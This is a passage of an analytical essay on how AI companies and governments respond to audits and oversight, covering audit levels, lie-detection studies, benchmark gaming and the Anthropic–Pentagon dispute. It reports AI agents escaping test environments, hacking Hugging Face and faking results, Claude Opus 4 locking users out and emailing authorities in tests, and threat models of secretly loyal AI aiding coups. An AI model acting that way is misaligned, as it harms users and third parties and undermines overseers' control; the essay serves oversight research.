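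The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), compared with $0.12 for the same model on a graphics chip outside the sealed area, and was about 100 times slower. Schnabl and colleagues expect that suitable graphics chips could cut the cost difference to about fivefold. But the sealed hardware they considered could not run a model across several such chips, as the largest models require. Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker, which in the prototype was Amazon, a company that also sells AI.

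Even perfect verification hardware would prove only that a particular model got a given score on a test. It could not show that the test measures anything dangerous, or that the company has no riskier model elsewhere.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call the second of these problems an abstraction error: an audit's findings are correct for what it examined but wrong for the company as a whole. An auditor might test a well-behaved public chatbot and miss an internal model with far more permissions, or the company might change a filter the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover whole companies, and they grade audits by how much a reader can rely on the results.

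| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can detect | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from the outside, and a few internal documents | Some honest mistakes about that system | Yes, in early pilots |
| 2 | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use, staff from several departments | More mistakes, and gaps between policy and practice, but probably not fraud | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
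| 3 | Several years | All the internals, and any area of concern | Subtle errors and some deliberate deception | No |
| 4 | Continuous | All the company's systems, hardware and decision-making | Active attempts to deceive the auditor | No |

The proposal recommends the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The audits that companies could undergo would therefore mostly catch honest mistakes, but the record in other fields suggests that an auditor of powerful people should also expect deliberate deception. A first-level audit is still useful, as long as nobody treats passing it as proof that nothing is wrong, as Ukrainian voters might when a declaration passes the automated check.

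Many of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that assess AI or hope to, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. But they openly acknowledge its limits, citing Enron and Wirecard, which both collapsed in fraud after auditors had approved their accounts.

### When extra data can replace access

Companies are most reluctant to let outsiders see a model's internal calculations. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what an auditor loses without this access. They trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied each network's size, number of queries and level of access to the inside of the audited model.

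One audit estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Making more queries mattered much more than seeing inside the model, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs. In this case, a company could refuse access to the internals and compensate by allowing more queries.

The second audit checked whether the developer had cheated by passing off the model's answer to one query as its answer to another. The researchers scored the auditor by how often it ranked a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 50%. An auditor who saw only the model's final prediction scored about 50% with any amount of data or computing power. Seeing the model's raw score and all its internal layers raised the average to roughly 69%. Extra data could not replace access in this audit, the only one that looked for cheating by the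 developer, so an offer of more queries in exchange for less access is least useful when auditors suspect the developer of cheating.

The third audit tested whether the network could detect lies by four openly available language models. On the scale just described, it scored 90% with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals, 92% with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 98% with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. With full access and the most data, it averaged 99% on the kind of lie it had been trained on but only 67% on new kinds.

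That drop is worse than it looks if lies are as rare as the irregular claims in the earlier expenses example (100 in 10,000) and the detector again wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. If suspicion scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that scores 99% catches about 95 of the 100 lies, and one that scores 67% catches about 15. The share of flagged replies that are actually lies therefore falls from 16% to 3%. Two of the three experiments used very small models, and the third trained on lies that the models had been told to tell, so none of these figures should be applied directly to a frontier model.

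### What OpenAI let investigators see

OpenAI set the terms of the Hugging Face investigation. It limited the dates to 26 June to 13 July and agreed on seven questions in advance. The scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned remedies. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the main model involved. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's own 37-page report covered the whole episode, but METR did not see it before publication or check its claims.

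Within those limits, OpenAI was generous. It first allowed the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice. On the last visit, it gave them a fuller set of transcripts because they had pointed out gaps in the earlier one. The transcripts included the agents' unredacted private reasoning. OpenAI seems to have limited the investigation mainly by defining its scope. A scope that both sides have agreed to is harder to object to than a missing file.

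METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data to find the causes.

The companies have good reasons for caution. As Goyal and colleagues note, outsiders can use even ordinary query access to extract training data or copy a model's abilities, and deeper access could expose users' private information. Brundage and colleagues know of at least two frontier developers that have had research secrets stolen. These risks justify secure rooms, confidentiality agreements and sealed hardware. If a company refused access even on those terms, its stated reasons would be harder to believe.

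AI auditors will therefore probably get a model's outputs and a selection of records, but not its internals or a full account of the company's computing. This prediction will be wrong if, by the end of 2027, outside auditors at two leading developers can choose which internal models and logs to examine and have publicly confirmed that they received them.

### Choosing the best score

Until outsiders have better access, much of the public evidence about AI models comes from benchmarks, standard tests with published scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking in which users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. It found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

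Picking the best of many results raises a score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each version's measured score differs from its true score by a random amount, typically about 10 points. The best of 27 identical versions will then score about 20 points too high on average. A company that tested only one version gets no such boost, so the ranking partly reflects how many versions each company tested.

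Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and pointed out that private testing helps developers find out which version users prefer. That is a fair reason to allow private testing, but not to hide the number of attempts. Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which differed from the version it released to the public. The released version ranked far lower.

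If companies published every attempt, they would lose most of the advantage of making many. Checking that the tested model is the one customers use is harder, but auditors at the second assurance level would compare the statistical signatures of the two. Sealed hardware would be a more reliable check if it could run such large models.

Of these predictions, the most likely to hold is that companies will game the audits, because gaming takes little effort and often breaks no rule. Once AI auditors read companies' safety documents, companies will probably write those documents with the software in mind, as listed companies already do with their annual reports. If unannounced tests of the versions that customers use matched the companies' published scores over several releases, this prediction would be wrong, and there would be little gaming to worry about.

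### Who picks the evaluator

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators working inside their companies with employee-like access, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Vennavally-Rao reported in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (2026) that more than 100 AI experts had signed a public letter calling for independent oversight. Geoffrey Hinton backed the letter, which set conditions for the evaluators' work.

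Anthropic itself chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. It is also paying for the work, though it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat suggests that Anthropic is right. Admitting a conflict of interest is better than hiding it but doesn't remove it, and Anthropic could start paying into a pool with its rivals now.

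A large consultancy brings staff and experience with confidential work, but it may also bring habits that weaken an audit. When Europe began to require audits of online platforms, Terzis and colleagues warned that traditional auditors could reduce ambitious research methods to standard checklists, or lose them through subcontracting and tight deadlines.

METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it depends on them in other ways. It accepted free computing credits for the OpenAI investigation and used about $400,000 worth. It also admits that when it made judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, it considered the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators again. METR stands by its conclusions, and few auditors are this open about such pressure. But any auditor faces it when those being audited can choose not to invite the auditor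 back.

An AI auditor would add another kind of dependence, because the companies under audit make the best models to build it from. An auditor could use a rival's model instead. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems, which Brundage and colleagues consider promising. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two later came close to a further agreement. Rivals have the skill to find serious faults and a commercial reason to look for them. But each also knows that the other will soon test its models in turn, and neither gains if the public comes to distrust the whole industry.

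If AI companies capture their outside evaluators, they will probably do it by choosing lenient ones, which requires no bribes. Someone could test this by listing every outside evaluation and checking whether the evaluators who wrote the most damaging reports were rehired as often as the rest. If they were, the companies are not choosing evaluators for leniency.

### Who edits the report

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that embedded staff would carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion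 included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what outside evaluators publish, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may say when it has made large cuts.

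The hard cases are facts that are both trade secrets and evidence of danger. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, a company's training methods may be its most valuable secret and also the reason its models misbehave.

The METR report shows one way to handle this. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. But METR could state at the top of the report whether the cuts had removed anything important to its conclusions, and it said they had not, except where noted in the text. Readers still have to trust METR, but not OpenAI. A neutral referee with access to the full text would be better, especially when the evaluator has less of a reputation to protect.

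Other opponents criticize the evaluators. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Such ties may influence which risks an evaluator looks for, and they matter most when readers can't check the evidence because of redactions.

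*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms. In 24 of them, the owner eventually gave up the system. Owners often tried to avoid scrutiny by discrediting or ignoring critics. Because the researchers needed well-documented disputes, the cases are not a random sample and don't show how common these tactics are.

Companies will probably respond to AI auditors first by redacting their reports and second by complaining about their error rates. The complaint may often be justified, given how unreliable METR found its own AI tools, but it would be awkward for a company whose own model powered the auditor. This prediction would be wrong if AI auditors' reports regularly appeared with serious findings intact and the companies asked only for factual corrections.

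### Subpoenas and narrow definitions

OpenAI has been less welcoming to critics it did not invite. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it. One was Encode, a small group that had helped promote SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had demanded his private communications about the bill. OpenAI replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups. Encode denied that Musk was funding it.

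The question about funding was reasonable in a lawsuit against Musk, but the demand for messages about a state safety law is much harder to connect with that lawsuit. A small group also has to spend time and pay lawyers to respond to a subpoena, even if it has nothing to hide. Still, these groups were campaigners, not auditors, and OpenAI later gave METR's investigators over a thousand transcripts. The subpoenas are better evidence of how a company may treat an AI auditor that outsiders run without its permission than of how it may treat one it has hired.

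Companies that face a legal duty can also argue about what the law covers. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the Hugging Face attack did not trigger that duty because, as Goyal and colleagues explain, the law defines such incidents narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. To its credit, OpenAI published its own account anyway, but it chose the timing and contents, and the company it had attacked already knew about the incident.

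New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a first violation can carry a fine of up to $1 million. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in worldwide revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times New York's maximum for a first violation.

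Larger fines give companies more reason to resist, as in the first section's model, so the strongest legal fights are likely to be in Europe. One may start soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The exemption has a sensible purpose, but an agent that hacks a company during a test still harms that company.

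AI companies will more likely dispute whether a duty applies to a particular incident than ask a court to strike down a whole law. This prediction would look weaker if they regularly reported borderline incidents to regulators within the deadline, or if they sued to overturn the audit and reporting laws.

### Lobbying over the audit laws

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required annual independent audits of frontier AI developers. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting some of them, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill. SB 53, which passed the following year, requires reports but not audits.

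Illinois has since gone further with SB 315, which requires annual audits by independent third parties and passed with broad support (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the audits start in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

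OpenAI may have changed its mind because AI agents, including its own, had become more dangerous. It may also have decided that some law was coming and that this one was tolerable. A less flattering explanation is that the law gives OpenAI an advantage over smaller companies. Critics make a similar charge in the headline of Reed (2026), *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*. If an audit costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but only 0.025% for one that earns $20 billion. The largest companies can therefore gain from an audit law even if they dislike being audited. All three explanations could be true, and an endorsement alone doesn't show which ones are.

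People in the industry are also funding both sides of the fight over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that supports regulation. When Illinois's governor, J. B. Pritzker, signed SB 315, he blamed special interests for the lack of a federal law (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

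Companies can also try to write the standards themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating a standards body for the industry, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026) adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. The three companies know more about their models than any government does, and a shared standard would stop each of them from choosing the easiest test. But they would be deciding what their own auditors look for. Brundage and colleagues propose that a non-profit supervise the auditors, using standards approved by the government, and have the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

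The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would impose a much more intrusive check by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A company could not choose these evaluators or decline to renew their contract, so it would lose the two easiest ways to control them. However, the evaluators would answer to a government that might want to favour or punish particular companies, so developers have a legitimate reason to ask who appoints them and who can see their findings.

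The leading developers will probably support audits by private firms that they select, but try to weaken or delay any law that puts government evaluators on their premises. The SAFE AI Act is an early test. This prediction would be wrong if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all endorsed the act's embedded evaluators without asking for control over access or publication. It would understate their resistance if the companies that endorsed the Illinois law backed a federal bill to override it before the first audits are due in 2028.

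## How governments respond to AI that checks them

A company that dislikes an audit can hold back records, choose a lenient auditor or go to court. A government can also change the law the audit depends on, classify the records and punish whoever supplies the software. Governments have already responded in milder ways. Missouri's attorney general threatened AI companies over a ranking of presidents, Zhejiang's discipline bodies confirm their own software's alerts, and Russia scrambled its election results. No government is known to let an AI system report on its soldiers or spies to outsiders. The closest evidence comes from nuclear inspectors' cameras in Iran and from a 2026 dispute over what an American company could forbid the military to do with its AI.

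### Two decades of cameras in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It cannot keep inspectors in every plant, so it installs cameras and seals equipment. Inspectors who return weeks later can tell whether anyone has moved anything. Iran has accepted such cameras since the 2000s, and it accepted more under a 2015 agreement that gave it relief from sanctions. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions.

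In December 2020, after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament passed a law restricting inspections. From February 2021 the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras kept recording, but Iran kept the footage. The agency's seals made the footage hard to alter, but Iran could still withhold it. Iran promised to hand it over if the sanctions ended and threatened to erase it if they did not. The sanctions stayed, and the agency reported for years afterwards that it had not seen the recordings.

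That June, apparent sabotage at a workshop for centrifuge parts in Karaj destroyed one of the cameras. Iran suggested that the saboteurs had exploited the cameras, which the agency denied. In June 2022 the agency's board censured Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras, but left about 40 others that an older and more basic agreement required it to keep.

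Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran's parliament then passed another law, suspending cooperation altogether, and the inspectors left. Iran and the UN nuclear watchdog signed a new inspection protocol in Cairo that September, as a photograph in CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) shows, but Iran abandoned it within months. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

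Inspectors still have no access to the sites bombed in 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting on 19 November. Iran's ambassador replied that this blamed the victim for the aggressor's actions, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), published by the Iranian state outlet PressTV. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring under threat of attack but is firmly committed to resuming its obligations once conditions allow, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

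### What a refusal reveals

Iran's refusal in 2022 came within days of the board's censure, which suggests retaliation more than a sudden need to hide something. Iran removed only the cameras that the 2015 agreement had added, so inspectors could still measure uranium at the declared enrichment plants. They knew that they had mainly lost their view of where Iran made its centrifuges.

A country's refusal to admit inspectors is stronger evidence of concealment when innocent countries rarely refuse. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that a country is hiding something, and that it would refuse access 90% of the time if it were and 10% of the time if it were not. A refusal then raises the chance of concealment to 69% (0.18 out of 0.26). Now suppose somebody has bombed the country's nuclear sites and threatens to do it again. An innocent country might then refuse 70% of the time,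 because inspectors' reports could help the next attack. In that case, a refusal raises the chance of concealment only to 24% (0.18 out of 0.74).

The inspectors therefore lost their access because of the strikes, and Iran's refusal became much harder to interpret. The same would apply to an AI system that checked a government's military work. A government could refuse to share logs without looking guilty if a leak could help an enemy.

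Turning the cameras back on would not show inspectors what happened while they were off. Suppose a workshop can make ten centrifuge rotors a day and its cameras are off for 300 days. It could have made up to 3,000 rotors. If the government declares 2,000 and inspectors count 2,000, up to 1,000 more could be stored elsewhere. Purchase records for the raw materials might narrow the range, but the government keeps those records too. The agency concluded that it could not recover its lost knowledge of Iran's centrifuge production.

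Uranium is easier to check because inspectors can weigh what they find. Just before the 2025 strikes, the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. But some of that uranium may now be under rubble, so a shortfall could mean either that Iran had moved it or that nobody could dig it out.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted

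US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The fullest public account of how the relationship broke down is the ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. "Department of War" is the government's new name for the Defense Department. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

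That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

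On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree and threatened to designate it a "supply chain risk" if it refused. Congress created that label for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Hegseth also said he might use a wartime production law to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential.

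Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the case for the designation, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

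Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of the contract. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. That threatened loss matters more to other suppliers than the lost contract, because any of them could face the same choice.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin decided the California case, and a three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit decided the other, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

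| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, DC, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

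Both courts relied on the timing of the department's actions. In the majority opinion reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the department had acted against it only when negotiations failed. Lin noted that the department had accepted the restrictions for two years and had mentioned a supply chain risk only after the dispute reached the press.

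We can't settle this from the dates, because Amodei's final refusal and his public criticism came in the same statement. Michael's memo is more useful because it lists both Anthropic's contract terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as reasons for distrust. The breadth of the ban also supports Lin's view. If Hegseth only feared that Claude would fail in an operation, he had no reason to stop a contractor from using it for work unrelated to the military.

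The appeals court's argument about the exclusion itself was better. Anthropic showed that it cannot change or switch off a model once the department has installed it. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's answer that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The department will need new versions, and Anthropic trains its values into each one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be "noble" but held them irrelevant.

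Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deception and sabotage, not a supplier that enforces its restrictions openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic must accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

As of late November, the Pentagon is allowed to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

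### Forbidding a use without being able to see it

This dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, and very little about letting anyone check what the military did. Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in the contract, and the company could not see the department's prompts. The military version of Claude scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the scoring cannot block anything. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from the press.

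The closest thing to a check was an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports in the court record link the question to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael still cited the question as a reason to doubt whether the software would keep working. A government that reacts this way to one question from a supplier is unlikely to let a supplier monitor it routinely.

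Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces fight, "not unelected tech executives". This is a serious point, because voters cannot remove Amodei and a commander should not have to wonder mid-operation whether a company will object. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

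The argument supports choosing another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easy, but not punishing Anthropic for refusing. It also assumes that someone will enforce the law. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman says that the department has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. That may be true, but the work is secret, so the public has only the department's word for it. Congress could check without giving a company any say in military decisions, so Hegseth's objection to a vendor's veto does not apply to congressional oversight.

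Rival suppliers do not seem to have won a right to check either. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use", and he told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon just as Anthropic lost its own. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater". Amodei was an angry competitor, though, and Lin mentions the layer only in passing in the ruling. Oversight depends on whether the layer keeps records and whether anyone outside the department can read them. Government contracts often forbid the supplier to retain any data, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, an article from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI.

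The appeals court's ruling may make it even riskier for suppliers to monitor how officials use their products. The 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to "surveil," deny or disrupt its use. If a supplier's good intentions do not matter, a hidden feature that reported officials' conduct to outsiders would fit that definition at least as well as Anthropic's restrictions did.

### An assistant that reports its user

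Anthropic had already seen how people react to an AI system that might report them. In May 2025, it published safety tests of a new model, Claude Opus 4. In some made-up scenarios, the model could use email and other tools, was told to act boldly, and had evidence of serious wrongdoing by its user, such as faking drug trial results. The model often locked the user out of the computer system or emailed the media and law enforcement.

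An Anthropic researcher described this on social media, and the post spread quickly. Some developers called the behaviour a betrayal of trust and advised people to stop using Claude. Others asked what would happen when the model misunderstood what it saw. The researcher deleted the post and explained that the behaviour was not a product feature and did not happen in ordinary use. Developers who then ran similar tests on other companies' models found that several also reported their users.

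The worry about mistakes is sound, because even a tiny error rate produces many false accusations across millions of tasks. A model also receives only part of the evidence, which may not show that an odd-looking document is a draft, a joke or a test. But critics focused almost entirely on the company that had run the test and published the result. Other developers may have concluded that it was safer not to run such tests.

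This was a few days of argument among people who follow AI closely, so it isn't direct evidence about officials. Officials would have the same objections, and they also have state secrets to protect. Where an assistant sends its report probably matters a great deal. An assistant that contacts a journalist on its own initiative is close to a leaker, while one that sends a record to an inspector general, under a published rule that every user knows about, is closer to a bank's fraud alert.

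### Logs that someone else holds

Proposals for overseeing governments' own AI start from the concern that AI could remove an existing check on leaders, which is that people can refuse to carry out their orders. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some military commanders refused his orders or stalled. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a leader who replaced soldiers and civil servants with obedient AI systems would no longer need anyone's cooperation. Their analysis concerns systems that outperform the best human experts, and the systems the Pentagon was buying in 2025 were less capable than that.

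AI systems are easier to audit than people in one respect, because they leave far more written traces. Forethought proposes that the US government log all its use of AI, treat the logs as federal records, and have software send suspicious entries to a body such as a congressional committee or the court that approves intelligence surveillance.

Cameras in Iran recorded for more than a year, but inspectors could not see the footage because Iran held it. A log on the department's own servers would probably fail in the same way. To prevent this, the system would have to send a copy of each entry to an independent body immediately. Each entry could also contain a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that deleting one would leave a visible break.

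Officials could still use a second system that kept no log. Comparing the log with an independent total would catch some of this use. If a cloud company billed the department for 10 million requests and the log contained 9.4 million, somebody would have to explain the other 600,000. This check wouldn't work for a model running on the government's own computers, because no outside company would bill for the requests.

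The easiest way for a government to resist is to classify the records, which lets it keep them all while restricting who may read them. The statute would therefore have to name the readers, and they would need enough staff. Suppose a department makes a million requests a day and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Checking those 1,000 flags at ten minutes each would take about 21 people working full-time, all with high security clearances. If the committee had three, most flags would go unread, as happened in Vallejo.

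Forethought also wants intelligence and military whistleblowers to be able to speak to Congress, and GAO to have more capacity to audit AI used for national security. Whistleblowers are probably the best defence against an unlogged system, since it has to be set up by someone who could report it, but that defence weakens as AI does more of the setup.

### Models for legislators and courts

A committee that receives millions of log entries will need strong AI of its own to read them. Forethought recommends training, custom tools and technical staff for legislators and judges. At present, the executive branch has the advantage. Forethought notes that a recent executive order allows parts of that branch to get privileged access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners do.

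The Anthropic dispute exposed a risk for Congress and the courts if they buy AI models through the executive branch. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, an executive agency that buys for the whole government, to supply Claude to all three branches. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the General Services Administration immediately suspended them from its shared AI platform. The court did not report that Congress or the judges lost any tools they were using. But a president should not be able to cut off a congressional committee's access to a tool it uses to examine executive departments. Congress and the courts could avoid this by signing their own contracts and paying from their own budgets.

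Legislatures using AI to audit the executive would still need access to its records. A strong model can search a million records for signs of unlawful surveillance, but it cannot find records that the executive has withheld. An executive with something to hide gains more from withholding records as the legislature's tools improve.

### Several suppliers

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, partly in case one supplier's systems are secretly loyal to someone. Suppose each supplier independently has a 10% chance of being compromised in this way, and a coup needs control of more than half of the military's AI systems. The risk is 10% with one supplier but about 3% with three equal suppliers, because at least two would have to be compromised. The benefit shrinks if the suppliers copy each other's methods or if a coup needs a smaller share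 of the force. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions.

Having more suppliers makes other abuses easier. An official who wants to spy on political opponents needs only one model that will help. If each supplier had an 80% chance of refusing, a government with one supplier would be refused 80% of the time. With four, all of them would refuse only 41% of the time. Hegseth used this advantage when he told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from.

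Rules that bind every supplier would remove most of that advantage. If a statute required all AI in government to keep the same logs and refuse the same few things, the Pentagon could not get better terms by changing supplier, and it could not accuse one company of imposing its own politics. Forethought thinks such rules could be added to the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year. A Defense Department directive currently governs autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time.

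A statute is harder to withdraw, but Iran's parliament twice legislated against the inspectors. Legal limits protect an audit from an executive acting alone, but much less so when the legislature supports the executive. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argue that even powerful people have reason to support limits before they know who will benefit from abusing the systems. This argument is most persuasive to a party that expects to lose office and least persuasive to one that has just gained control of the AI.
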